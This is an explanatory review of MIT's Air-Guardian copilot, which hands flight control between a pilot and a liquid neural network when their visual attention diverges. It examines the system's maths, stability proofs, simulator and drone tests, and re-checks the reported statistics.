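# Air-Guardian: Ramin Hasani and colleagues' AI copilot that compares its attention with the pilot's

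## What Air-Guardian is and where it came from

Air-Guardian is an experimental AI copilot that shares the controls of an aircraft with a human pilot. It compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the camera image that most influence its own neural network, and it takes over when the two differ too much. Researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) built it and tested it in a flight simulator and on a drone, but not on an aircraft with people on board.

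Suppose a pilot is flying toward a waypoint over hilly ground and looks down at a message on a cockpit monitor. An eye tracker records the new gaze position. Meanwhile, a neural network called the guardian computes its own flight commands from the forward camera, and the terrain ahead still influences those commands most. Once the distance between the pilot's gaze and the part of the image that most influences the guardian passes a set threshold, the guardian's commands steer the plane. When the pilot looks up, the two points come back together and the pilot regains control. The MIT News article *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* presents this kind of overload, with too many monitors at a critical moment, as the problem the system is meant to address.

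Lianhao Yin, Makram Chahine, Tsun-Hsuan Wang and colleagues, including Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus, described the system in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (2022) and presented it in 2023 at IROS, a large robotics conference. Yin was a lead author, and Rus, the director of CSAIL, was the senior author. The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory, the Air Force's AI Accelerator at MIT, the Office of Naval Research and Boeing provided part of the funding.

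Hasani, then a research affiliate at CSAIL, invented liquid neural networks, the type of network inside the guardian. They are recurrent networks, which carry a state from one moment to the next, and their speed of response depends on their input. According to WeAreDevelopers' *Dr. Ramin Hasani*, a speaker profile for a July 2026 conference, the work goes back to a doctorate in Vienna, and Hasani is now co-founder and chief executive of Liquid AI. Going by the layer list in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), none of the 24 layers in the company's newest models is a liquid network of the kind in Air-Guardian.

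### Why use attention as the trigger

In shared control, a human and a machine can both steer the same vehicle. Yin and colleagues call this "parallel autonomy", a phrase that *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (2017), by Schwarting, Alonso-Mora, Rus and colleagues, had used for cars. Shared control needs a rule for who gets the controls and when. The rule usually depends on a measured risk or an unsafe state of the vehicle, such as a plane flying too low or banking too steeply.

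Guardrails, the software in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), is a recent example of the usual approach. It computes two commands from the aircraft's state, one for the roll rate and one for the load factor (how many g the plane pulls), and doesn't use where the pilot is looking. It relies on a control barrier function, a formula whose value stays at or above zero while the aircraft is within its limits, and permits only commands that keep the value there. In September 2024, its developers flew it on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for testing autonomy. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including tests in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits.

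State-based protection can work very well if the state can be measured. Yin and colleagues want another trigger because, in visual flight, quantities such as the distance to an obstacle may not be available. A camera image can show a hillside getting closer without giving its distance in meters, so a rule such as "take over below 50 meters" can't be applied. Comparing attention requires only the image, the pilot's gaze and the guardian.

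MIT News also contrasts Air-Guardian, which can react to early signs of risk, with "traditional autopilot systems" that step in only at a safety breach. Systems like Guardrails make a better contrast, since an ordinary autopilot mostly holds a course and an altitude. Stephanie Gil, a Harvard computer scientist who did not work on the project, also highlighted the potential for earlier interventions. The idea is plausible because a pilot's eyes can wander some seconds before the plane goes off course. But pilots also look away for good reasons, such as checking the fuel, and a system that intervenes before anything has gone wrong will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

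Yin and colleagues do not intend Air-Guardian to replace all the other safety modules on an aircraft. In discussing its limitations, they make clear that as long as the pilot's attention and the guardian's agree, the pilot flies and the system does not check the pilot's actions. A pilot could therefore look straight at a hill and still fly into it. As future work, they propose adding safety constraints to the cooperation layer, the optimization step that combines the pilot's and the guardian's commands into the one command applied. They note that this would require training a network to predict the relevant quantities from the image. A fuller guarantee of safety would therefore need the estimates that the attention trigger was meant to avoid.

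### From a canyon to an eye tracker

The name is older than the attention idea. Knapp (2020), in *AirGuardian*, a master's thesis supervised by Rus at MIT, set out to lay the foundation for a fixed-wing plane flown jointly by a pilot and an autonomous system. Knapp developed the autonomous half and tested it on flight through canyons, with camera images and depth maps as input. Knapp tried both imitation learning (copying an expert) and reinforcement learning (trying actions and adjusting according to the rewards they earn). Reinforcement learning with a controller based on yaw (turning left or right) gave stable flight in canyons that were new to the system, even with wind gusts and changes in the terrain. This work left open how the system should share control with a pilot.

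Another thesis under Rus, Wrafter's *Autonomous Flight Arcade*, presented a suite of simulated environments for fixed-wing aircraft and drones in which both humans and artificial agents can fly. Air-Guardian's simulator comes from this suite. A shared-control experiment needs such a simulator because the person and the network have to be able to fly the same plane.

Yin and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on December 21, 2022. It already included the central mechanism, the comparison of two attention profiles, but the pilot was artificial and the guardian had learned by reinforcement learning. Such an experiment can show that the rule for handing over control works between two networks, but it can show little about people, whose gaze jumps around and who may not like losing the controls.

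The second version, dated September 20, 2023, is a rather different study. It has human pilots and eye tracking, and the researchers trained the guardian by behavior cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The study still uses an artificial pilot in the drone experiments, where Yin and colleagues first took the "human" attention from a network trained on one pilot's flights to imitate that pilot, and then used measured gaze as well.

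The revised 2023 text still contains a sentence stating that the system does not use eye gaze, which contradicts the abstract, experiments and conclusion. The sentence is probably left over from the 2022 version and does not describe the final system. VentureBeat added to the confusion between the versions by reporting that Air-Guardian uses a deep reinforcement learning model. That was true of the 2022 guardian, but the 2023 guardian learned by behavior cloning, both in the simulator and on the drone.

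Reinforcement learning can in principle find a way of flying that no expert has demonstrated, whereas behavior cloning trains the guardian to imitate examples. For the drone, these were roughly 100 expert flights in the woods, recorded across the seasons so that the backgrounds ranged from green leaves to bare trees against snow. Training reduced the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the network's command and the expert's. A known weakness of behavior cloning is that errors compound. A small mistake carries the drone to a position that the expert never visited, where the network has no example to copy and so makes a bigger mistake. Yin and colleagues added synthetic sequences to the training data to teach the drone to recover from such positions.

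### The guardian network

The guardian turns images into flight commands in three stages. First, convolutional layers pass small filters over the image to pick out visual features, starting with edges and textures and moving on to larger shapes. Next, a dense layer, in which every unit connects to every output of the layer before it, condenses the result into a short list of numbers. Finally, the liquid network combines those numbers with its memory of the preceding moments and outputs the command.

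In the simulator, the guardian has three convolutional layers and two control outputs. Its input is a raycast, an image the simulator makes by tracing lines from the aircraft to whatever they hit. On the drone, the guardian has five convolutional layers, takes color images of 144 by 256 pixels, and has four outputs: the speeds along three axes and the yaw rate.

The liquid network in both cases is a closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC. Earlier liquid networks define their state through a differential equation, a rule for how fast the state changes at each instant, and the computer has to solve it numerically in many small steps. A CfC replaces this with a formula that gives the state directly. Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, put the gain in speed at between one and five orders of magnitude.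 Their formula, split here into two steps, is

$$s = \sigma(-t f), \qquad \mathbf{x}(t) = s \odot g + (1 - s) \odot h$$

Here **x** is the network's state, **I** is the input (for the guardian, the features from the image) and *t* is time. The functions *f*, *g* and *h* are three small networks that share their first layers and take **x** and **I** as input. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

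The formula is a weighted average of the states produced by two networks, *g* and *h*. The gate *s* is the weight on *g*, and *h* gets the rest. At *t* = 0 the gate is one half, whatever the input. Over time the average shifts toward *h* if *f* is positive and toward *g* if *f* is negative, and it shifts faster when *f* is further from zero. In an invented example where *f* is 2, the gate drops to about 0.12 after one unit of time, so the state is 12% *g* and 88% *h*. If *f* is only 0.2, the gate is still at 0.45 and the mixture has barely changed. Since *f* depends on the input, what the camera picks up changes how fast the network responds. The word "liquid" refers to this variable speed.

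In the Air-Guardian paper, the CfC network is compared with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network introduced in 1997 and still widely used. Like the CfC, an LSTM has gates, and these control what enters, stays in and leaves a memory cell. But an LSTM works in discrete steps and treats the time between inputs as constant, whereas the CfC formula explicitly includes elapsed time.

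An attention map (or saliency map) is an image that shows how strongly each region of the input influences a network's calculation. The guardian's map comes from VisualBackProp, which computes it from the activity of the convolutional layers. This kind of attention is unrelated to the attention layers in language models. It also matches human attention less closely than the shared word suggests, since an eye tracker measures where the eyes point, while the map measures which pixels influence a calculation. Air-Guardian's rule for taking over depends on treating the two as comparable.

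### What came next

The group's later flight research turned to drones that fly themselves. Quach and colleagues, who include Chahine, Hasani and Rus, used 430 phone images to reconstruct an indoor flight room as a photorealistic 3D scene with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small, blurred blobs of color. They added simulated flight physics and red and blue spheres, then trained CfCs by behavior cloning to fly up to a sphere and turn left if it was red and right if it was blue. The networks trained on these simulated indoor flights then flew a real DJI M300, the same drone model used in the Air-Guardian tests, including on outdoor courses with several targets.

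This later work directly compares the two types of network. On a course of 100 targets in a plainer simulator, a CfC trained on three images a second got through 83.4 targets on average, and an LSTM trained at the same rate got through 1.4. Using a liquid network was not enough by itself, since a CfC trained at nine images a second averaged only 2.3 targets when it had to fly at three. In the reconstructed room, where each run had two targets, the gap at the matched rate was smaller, with 1.35 targets for the CfC and 1.04 for the LSTM. A CfC trained on irregularly timed images did best there, with 1.72. The networks flew without a human pilot, so these results don't show whether comparing attention is a good way to share the controls.

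Searches up to December 2026 found no later version of Air-Guardian and no deployment. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, the joint program of the Air Force and MIT that helped pay for the work, still listed a project called Air Guardian under Rus in August 2026, with the same agreement number as the paper. The project's description is much broader than the 2023 system. It describes software that suggests actions, combines data from many sensors and reasons about the intentions of its operator and of adversaries, but it doesn't mention eye tracking. A test pilot, Major Josh Rountree, was advising the project in early 2024, according to Robinson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accelerator*. Forbes praised the system in *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond*, an article of June 23, 2026 that MIT News excerpts, but the evidence was still the original tests.

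## How the system decides who flies

Air-Guardian decides who flies by comparing the pilot's attention with the guardian's in every frame of video. The steps are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that the rule can choose the pilot when it should choose the guardian, or the reverse.

### The pilot's attention

With an eye tracker, this step takes almost no calculation. In the simulator, the pilot and the guardian receive the same image, so the pilot's gaze position on the screen is also a position in the guardian's input.

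The other option, which the drone tests also used, is to replace the gaze with the attention map of a network that imitates one pilot. According to *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, such a network can stand in for pilots with different levels of skill. Testing this way needs no eye tracker, but it's a poor way to detect distraction. The map depends on the camera image, so it stays the same if the pilot looks down at a phone. At most, it can show that this pilot usually relies on different parts of the image than the guardian does.

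### The guardian's attention map

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues developed the method behind the guardian's map in *VisualBackProp* (2016), as a debugging tool for networks that steer self-driving cars. It had to be fast enough to run while the car was driving. On a GeForce GTX 970M graphics chip, it produced a map in 2 milliseconds on average, compared with 24.6 for the other method they tested.

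Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. The early layers' feature maps are detailed, but they respond to many things that don't matter for the command. The deep layers' maps contain mostly relevant information, but they are coarse. VisualBackProp combines the two:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
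2. Enlarge the deepest average to the size of the average from the layer before it.
3. Multiply these two maps together, pixel by pixel.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the average from the next layer back, and carry on until the map is as large as the input image.
5. Rescale the result so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

As an invented example, take a single row of pixels and suppose the deepest layer's average has two values, 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. Enlarging it to four pixels gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1. The layer before it has the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, perhaps because each of the two middle pixels contains a sharp edge. Multiplying the two rows pixel by pixel gives 0.18, 0.72, 0.08, 0.02. Both edges were equally strong in the earlier layer, but only the left one stands out in the map because the deepest layer responds strongly there.

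All of these numbers are activations, the values that the layers produced for this particular frame. Bojarski and colleagues stress that their method passes values back through the network "instead of gradients". A gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. They avoid gradients because a pixel can have a large gradient and still contribute little to what the network computes. Their formula for the map's value at a pixel *X* is

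$$\phi(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

Here γ(*X*) is the pixel's own value, and *c* is a constant. Each *P* is a path from the pixel through the network to the last convolutional layer, and the *a*ₑ are the activations along that path. The formula multiplies the activations along each path and adds the products, so a pixel scores highly if many strongly active paths start from it.

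The paths stop at the last convolutional layer, so the calculation leaves out the guardian's dense layer and CfC, which come after it. If the sign of the guardian's steering output were reversed, so that it turned left where it used to turn right, the attention map would be exactly the same. The later layers can still affect the map indirectly, because training adapts the convolutional layers to the layers after them. A guardian with a CfC can therefore end up with a different map from one with an LSTM.

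### From the map to the takeover

The system now has a gaze point for the pilot and a whole map for the guardian. To compare them, it reduces the map to its weighted center,

$$d_c = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *x*ᵢ is the position of pixel *i* and *w*ᵢ is its brightness in the attention map. If a network stands in for the pilot, the system reduces that network's map in the same way.

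In a hypothetical example, positions along a line across the image run from 0 to 100. The guardian's map has a weight of 0.8 for a waypoint at position 70 and 0.2 for a rock at position 20, so its center is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. If the pilot is looking at 30, the distance is 30, and with a takeover threshold of 20, the guardian takes over. If the pilot's eyes then move to 45, the distance drops to 15 and the pilot gets the controls back, even though there is nothing at 45 to look at.

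Written as a formula, the rule sets a switch *I* to 1 when the guardian should fly and to 0 when the pilot should:

$$I = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|d_R - d_G\| > d_f \\ 0 & \text{if } \|d_R - d_G\| \le d_f \end{cases}$$

The pilot's center is *d*_R, the guardian's is *d*_G, and *d*_f is the takeover threshold. Equation 2 in the paper reverses the two inequalities. As printed, the guardian would take over from pilots who look at the right place and leave the controls with pilots who don't. In both the abstract and the description of the experiments, the guardian takes over when the distance is large, so the mistake is almost certainly in the printed equation and not in the software. The explanation under the equation also mentions a threshold for an "amplitude difference", which isn't in the rule and may be left over from a version with two criteria.

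Yin and colleagues tuned the threshold to balance the pilot's control against the performance of the whole system, but the text doesn't give its value. With a low threshold, the guardian flies most of the time, and with a very high one it never does. They also suggest learning what the attention difference looks like when a pilot is distracted and using that pattern as the trigger instead. This could help with quick glances, because the printed rule doesn't average over time, and a pilot who looks at the edge of the screen for a moment can lose the controls.

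A bigger problem comes from the averaging itself. Imagine a flight through a canyon in which the guardian's map gives equal weight to the walls at positions 10 and 90. The weighted center is 50, where the map shows nothing at all. A pilot staring at the empty space at 50 keeps control. A pilot who notices the plane drifting left and checks the wall at 10 is 40 away from the center and loses control, while looking at one of the two things that the guardian's own map marks as most important. (In a real canyon, the gap in the middle may well be a sensible place to look. The rule would just be right by accident.)

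The same problem occurs in other fields that use this kind of average. Yang and Yeh (2025), in *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection*, point out that a map with one peak at position 2 and a map with two peaks at 0 and 4 both average to 2. *Physics-Informed Tracking (PIT)* (2026) uses the weighted center to follow objects in images and describes it as "sensitive to distant activations". In the waypoint example, the rock has a fifth of the total weight but moves the center from 70 to 60, which is half the threshold.

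Yin and colleagues justify using centers by their finding that the map of a guardian with a CfC highlights the goal position, whereas an LSTM's map has many highlights. They accept that other networks would need more criteria for takeover. If the CfC guardian's map has only one highlight, the center falls on it and the canyon problem doesn't arise. But later in the paper they describe the guardian as distributing its attention among waypoints and "environmental constraints", such as canyon walls. A guardian that avoids obstacles on its way to a waypoint would presumably need to respond to both. Measuring the distance from the gaze to the nearest strong highlight, instead of to the center, would fix the canyon example.

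### Combining the two commands

The switch *I* and the two commands go into the cooperation layer. Its optimization problem is Equation 3 of the paper, written here with a separate symbol for each of the two penalties:

$$\min_{\mathbf{u}} \sum_{i=k}^{k+H_p} \left( P_i + I\,G_i \right)$$

$$\text{where}\quad P_i = \|\mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{u}_{R,i}\|_{Q_h} \quad\text{and}\quad G_i = \|\mathbf{u}_i - \mathbf{u}_{G,i}\|_{Q_G}$$

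$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{x}_{k+1} = g(\mathbf{x}_k, \mathbf{u}_k), \quad \mathbf{y}_k = q(\mathbf{x}_k), \quad \mathbf{y}_k \in \mathbb{S}$$

The applied command is **u**, the pilot's is **u**_R and the guardian's is **u**_G. *P*ᵢ is the penalty for departing from the pilot's command at time step *i*. *G*ᵢ is the penalty for departing from the guardian's, and it counts only when *I* is 1. The matrices *Q*_h and *Q*_G set the weight of each penalty. The sum starts at the current time step *k* and extends *H*_p steps ahead, so the layer plans a short sequence of commands.

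The last line contains the constraints. The function *g* predicts the aircraft's next state **x** from its present state and the command, *q* turns the state into an output **y**, and 𝕊 is the set of safe outputs. The constraints rule out any command that would produce an output outside 𝕊, however small its penalty.

When *I* is 0 and the constraints hold, the best choice is simply the pilot's command. When *I* is 1, the layer has to trade one penalty against the other. Suppose that steering runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), that the pilot's command is −0.4 and the guardian's is +0.6, and that their weights are 1 and 9. With squared penalties, the cost is

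$$(u + 0.4)^2 + 9\,(u - 0.6)^2$$

This is lowest at the weighted average of the commands, (1 × (−0.4) + 9 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.5. The plane turns right, a little less sharply than it would under the guardian alone.

The paper calls the layer a quadratic program, which implies squared penalties, but the printed equation has no squares. Without them, the total penalty in this example is lowest at exactly 0.6, because each small step toward the pilot's command adds nine times as much penalty as it removes. Squaring the penalties makes the system blend the two commands instead of giving all the control to the side with the greater weight.

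Yin and colleagues report that in the experiments, the guardian's command fully determined the flight when the guardian was on, and the pilot's did when it was off. The squared version of Equation 3 can produce this only if the pilot's weight becomes negligible whenever *I* is 1, since the equation never removes the pilot's penalty. Complete switching has the advantage of not averaging conflicting commands. If the pilot steers left around a tree (−0.4) and the guardian steers right (+0.6), blending the commands with equal weights gives 0.1, which is nearly straight at the tree. The drawback is that the steering jumps from −0.4 to +0.6 in a single frame when the pilot's gaze crosses the threshold.

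The researchers added the cooperation layer after they had trained the guardian, so the guardian never learned to fly with a partner. Yin told MIT News that both the layer and the whole process from image to command can be trained because they are differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in any setting would change the output and adjust the setting accordingly. This is realistic for the optimization problem. Xiao, Wang and colleagues, including Chahine, Hasani and Rus, trained a similar layer as part of a network that drives a car in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022). The takeover rule is harder to train because its switch jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. A small change in the threshold therefore usually changes nothing, which gives the computer no information about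 how to adjust it. Training the rule would first require replacing the jump with a smooth curve.

### The stability proof

An appendix to the paper gives two theorems about the takeover rule and the cooperation layer. One states that they bring the aircraft into the set of safe states, and the other that they make it converge to its reference, or target state. The convergence proof uses Lyapunov analysis, a standard technique in control theory. The technique involves finding a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If such a quantity exists, the system must settle at the target.

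The technique is fine, but the proofs assume most of what they are meant to show. Assumption 1 is that if the aircraft is safe and the guardian flies it, the aircraft will still be safe one step later. The guardian's safety is therefore a premise, and behavior cloning can't guarantee it. Assumption 2 is that some correction to the guardian's command leads to safety. The proof then takes the pilot's command to be the guardian's command plus this correction, so the pilot is assumed to be safe too, and it hardly matters which of them flies.

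The convergence theorem has the same problem. Assumption 3 already states that commands within a certain range of the guardian's bring the aircraft closer to its reference at each step. The proof tracks the aircraft's shrinking distance from the reference, but Equation 3 doesn't include that distance. It penalizes only departures from the pilot's and guardian's commands, so the cooperation layer doesn't itself steer the aircraft toward anything.

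The proof brings in attention through a remark that VisualBackProp computes the gradient of the network with respect to its input. Bojarski and colleagues explicitly designed VisualBackProp not to compute this gradient, and the main text of the Air-Guardian paper uses their formula, which works with the activations along paths. The gradient can differ a lot from VisualBackProp's values. It can be negative, for instance if a brighter pixel makes the network steer further left, while VisualBackProp's values run from 0 to 1. The gradient of the steering command must also pass through the dense layer and the CfC, which VisualBackProp leaves out.

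Even if the maps really were gradients, similar gradients wouldn't imply similar commands. Let *x* be the position of a waypoint on the line from 0 to 100, and let the guardian steer by 0.02*x* − 1 and the pilot by 0.02*x* − 0.2. Both commands change by 0.02 for each unit that the waypoint moves, so the gradients are identical. But when the waypoint is straight ahead at 50, the guardian's command is 0 and the pilot's is 0.8, a hard right turn away from it. A bound on the difference in gradients limits how quickly the gap between the commands can grow as the image changes, but not how large the gap is to begin with.

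The proof also assumes that the two whole maps are close, but the takeover rule compares only their centers. In the canyon example, a pilot network with a single highlight at 50 would have the same center as a guardian with highlights at 10 and 90, even though the maps don't overlap. With an eye tracker, there is no pilot map to compare. The evidence for Air-Guardian's safety therefore has to come from the flight tests.

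### Checking the pilot's command

Yin and colleagues concede that the system can't fully guarantee safety, because it doesn't check the pilot's command while the two attention centers agree. They describe the design as based on trust between the system and the pilot.

Hasani and colleagues propose image-based safety constraints as a future addition, so the tested system presumably flew without them. Equation 3 already has a place for these constraints, in the condition **y** ∈ 𝕊. With them, the layer could correct the pilot even when *I* is 0.

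Such a constraint could come from a control barrier function, the method behind Guardrails on the X-62. Let *h* be the plane's distance to a canyon wall minus a safety margin. A simple constraint is that *h* may not shrink faster than α*h*, where α is a chosen constant. If α is 0.2 per second, a plane with 100 meters to spare may approach the wall at up to 20 meters per second, and a plane with 50 meters to spare at up to 10. The optimization then picks the allowed command closest to the pilot's, so a pilot's command that is already allowed goes through unchanged.

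*h* is difficult to estimate from an image. If the network estimates 100 meters when the wall is 50 meters away, the constraint permits an approach at twice the proper speed. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle. The car crashed in 53% of runs without the constraints, 28% with constraints based on camera estimates, and 3% with constraints based on the true obstacle data. They attribute the remaining crashes with camera estimates mainly to imprecise or wrong estimates. Such a constraint would probably make Air-Guardian safer, but these results suggest that about half of the possible gain depends on estimating distances well.

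More recent work tries to avoid the estimates. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, run a safety filter in a photorealistic simulation, where the exact position of every obstacle is known. They then train a network to reproduce the filter's corrected commands from three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed command. On a real wheeled robot, this reduced collisions around moving obstacles. But the network only approximates the filter, so it has no safety guarantee. The method also needs a simulated copy of each place where the robot will drive, which a plane over unfamiliar terrain would not have.

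*VISION-SLS* (2026) keeps explicit constraints and accounts for errors in perception. It computes a tube around the planned path, wide enough to cover the possible errors, and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. In tests with a quadrotor model and onboard camera images, it reached the goal in every trial without violating a constraint. A version that did not account for perception errors succeeded in 29% of trials.

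## What the simulator and drone tests measured

Yin and colleagues tested Air-Guardian with six people in a simulated canyon and with six people flying a real drone toward a chair. In both tests, people did better with the guardian than without it. The simulator result is stronger because it is based on crash counts. But neither test included a comparison that could show whether the attention rule caused the improvement.

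### The canyon flights

The simulated aircraft is a fixed-wing plane. The Air-Guardian task matches the description of Canyon Run, an environment in *Autonomous Flight Arcade Challenge* (Tylkin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) where the plane has to stay below the rim of a narrow canyon and hit waypoints at different heights. The simulation includes lift, drag and a simple function that helps level the plane automatically, but it leaves out the turbulence near canyon walls.

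The guardian learned from two hours of expert flights. Yin and colleagues say they chose six participants with no training in the task because the guardian, with its own limited training, was no better than a professional pilot. The experiment therefore tested whether an autopilot of limited skill can help beginners. Each participant flew 10 rounds with the guardian and 10 without it, for a total of 60 rounds per condition. They steered with a joystick while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

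Over a fixed flying distance, the collision rate was 46% without the guardian and 23% with it. Yin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0004 for this difference. (A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the guardian actually had no effect.)

The mean reward per flight rose from 0.31 without the guardian to 0.49 with it. Each waypoint earned 0.5, and each time step without a crash earned 0.0001. If the whole reward came from waypoints, participants caught an average of 0.31 / 0.5 = 0.62 waypoints per flight without the guardian and 0.98 with it. The true averages must be lower, because some of the reward came from staying in the air (1,000 steps are worth a fifth of a waypoint). Participants must have caught no waypoint in more than a third of the unassisted flights, since otherwise the average would be higher than 0.62. So they were struggling with the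 task, and even with help they averaged less than one waypoint per flight.

The experiment doesn't test the claim in the paper's abstract that the guardian is "particularly effective" when information overload distracts the pilot. Yin and colleagues describe no second task, extra monitor or other planned distraction, and they don't compare distracted flights with attentive ones.

### The drone flights

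In the second experiment, six people flew a DJI M300 toward a red camping chair. Each person made 16 flights from four starting points, half of them with the guardian, making 48 flights with it and 48 without it. The guardian's network came from *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, earlier work by Chahine, Hasani and colleagues on flying to a target.

Yin and colleagues measured the drone's greatest distance from the straight line between the starting point and the chair, which fell from 1.03 to 0.86 on average, and its top speed, which fell from 1.56 to 1.10. The results table has no units, but they are presumably meters and meters per second.

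The reasoning is that a slower drone on a straighter path is less likely to hit something. That's sensible, but a drone that hovered at its starting point would get a perfect score of zero on both measures. The paper has no figures for collisions, flight time or how often the drone reached the chair. Yin and colleagues also concede that the task was relatively simple.

It's unclear whether the system tracked the participants' attention in these flights. Yin and colleagues used both an eye tracker and the network that imitates one pilot, and they don't make clear which produced the numbers in the paper. After the results, they write that they "also conducted experiments using the eye-tracking system in the field" and refer to a supplement, which searches in December 2026 did not turn up. The word "also" suggests that the numbers in the paper come from the network.

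If they do, we can learn very little about attention from the drone results. For at least five of the six participants, the network was imitating someone else, and its attention map couldn't change when a participant looked away.

### Checking the statistics

Yin and colleagues don't name their statistical tests. The last column below was recalculated for this report from their printed figures, using ordinary two-sided tests that treat every flight as independent. The collision calculation assumes 28 and 14 crashes in 60 rounds, the whole numbers closest to the printed rates.

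| Measure | Without guardian | With guardian | Reported p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (simulator) | 46% | 23% | 0.0004 | 0.007 |
| Mean reward (simulator) | 0.31 | 0.49 | none | 0.02 |
| Greatest deviation (drone) | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Top speed (drone) | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.00000157 | 0.00003 |

The collision result holds up, though it is weaker than reported. The gap between 0.0004 and 0.007 may come from an error in the standard deviations, which measure how much the results vary around their average. If each round either ends in a crash or doesn't, the standard deviation follows directly from the crash rate *r*:

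$$\sqrt{r(1-r)}$$

This gives a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points for a rate of 46% and 42 for a rate of 23%, but the printed values are 23 and 44. A standard t-test using the printed values gives a p-value between 0.0004 and 0.0005, very close to the reported one. So the reported p-value probably depends on a standard deviation less than half as large as it should be, unless Yin and colleagues were counting something other than crashes per round.

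A paired analysis could change the p-value for the collision result but wouldn't overturn the result. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of autonomous drones in simulated forests, uses this kind of analysis. Every control program flies exactly the same missions, and an exact McNemar test compares programs using only the missions in which one succeeded and the other failed. Suppose each canyon round with the guardian had a matching round without it. If the unassisted flight also crashed in all 14 pairs where the flight with the guardian crashed, the p-value would be about 0.0001. If the unassisted flight crashed in none of those 14 pairs, it would be about 0.04.

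Pairing matters more for the drone. Yin and colleagues write that the p-value "represents cases when the guardian is better than a human", which sounds like a one-sided test, one that looks only for a difference in the guardian's favor. They may also have paired flights with and without the guardian. This is a guess about their method, but a one-sided test with a correlation of about 0.3 between paired flights reproduces both reported drone p-values almost exactly. With the same pairing, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10 for path deviation. The reported value is below 0.05 in the text but exactly 0.05 in the table, so the evidence for a straighter path is marginal at best. The drop in top speed is much clearer.

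Only six people took part in each experiment, which limits all of these calculations whatever test is used. Ten rounds by one person are weaker evidence than one round each by ten people. If the guardian greatly helped two poor fliers and did nothing for the other four, the average could still look impressive. Yin and colleagues don't report results for each person. Even if all six improved, a simple test that counts each person once would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

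### What else could explain the improvement

The participants were new to the canyon task and flew 20 rounds each, so they probably got better with practice. If the rounds with the guardian came second, practice could explain some of the improvement. The paper doesn't give the order of the rounds.

Other researchers had already dealt with this problem. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave 12 people 20 practice rounds of a moon-landing game and then varied whether they flew first with or without an AI copilot. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) randomized the order for 16 people flying a simulated drone and compared the copilot with a placebo copilot that did nothing. A placebo is useful because people may fly differently, perhaps more boldly, when they think a machine will catch their mistakes.

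A bigger problem is that the guardian learned to fly the canyon from experts, while the participants hadn't learned it at all. Giving it the controls for part of the flight might therefore help regardless of why it gets them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), an assistant that responds to the pilot's actions and the surroundings, but doesn't use gaze, raised the share of successful landings by 28 people from 51.4% to 98.2%. The tasks are too different to compare the sizes of the improvements, but the landing result shows that a trained assistant can be useful without an eye tracker.

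Three further conditions would have helped to separate the guardian's skill from the value of the attention rule.

The simplest missing test is the guardian flying alone. If it crashed in 10% of rounds by itself, a team that crashed in 23% would be worse than the guardian alone. Reddy and colleagues tested their copilot alone, and it landed successfully less often than the human and copilot together, but also crashed less often. Their copilot needed a human because it wasn't given the location of the landing site. The guardian's input includes the waypoints, so it's less obvious what the human adds. Testing the guardian alone should have been easy, because Wrafter had already published human and AI baselines in the same suite of environments.

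The second condition is takeovers at random times, with the guardian flying for the same share of the flight as under the attention rule. Suppose again that the guardian alone would crash 10% of the time, an invented rate, and that the risk depends only on how long the guardian and the pilot each fly. A guardian that took over at random for 64% of the time would then bring the collision rate to 0.36 × 46% + 0.64 × 10%, or 23%. This matches the measured rate, even though the takeovers don't depend on attention. The real numbers may be quite different, but Yin and colleagues give neither the guardian's own crash rate nor the share of time it flew. Without that share, it's also hard to assess their claim that the system balances the guardian's involvement against the pilot's skill and attention.

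The third is a conventional trigger based on risk, like the limits that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* tested on a modified F-16. The argument for using attention is that distances to obstacles may not be available in visual flight. In this simulator, they were. Yin and colleagues themselves compare the guardian's raycast input to lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A rule such as "take over when the nearest wall is less than 20 meters ahead" would have been simple to program, and it is the obvious rival. If the attention rule couldn't beat it, the eye tracker would be an expensive way to get the same result. (A tie would still be interesting, because the attention rule might then be worth using where distances really are missing.)

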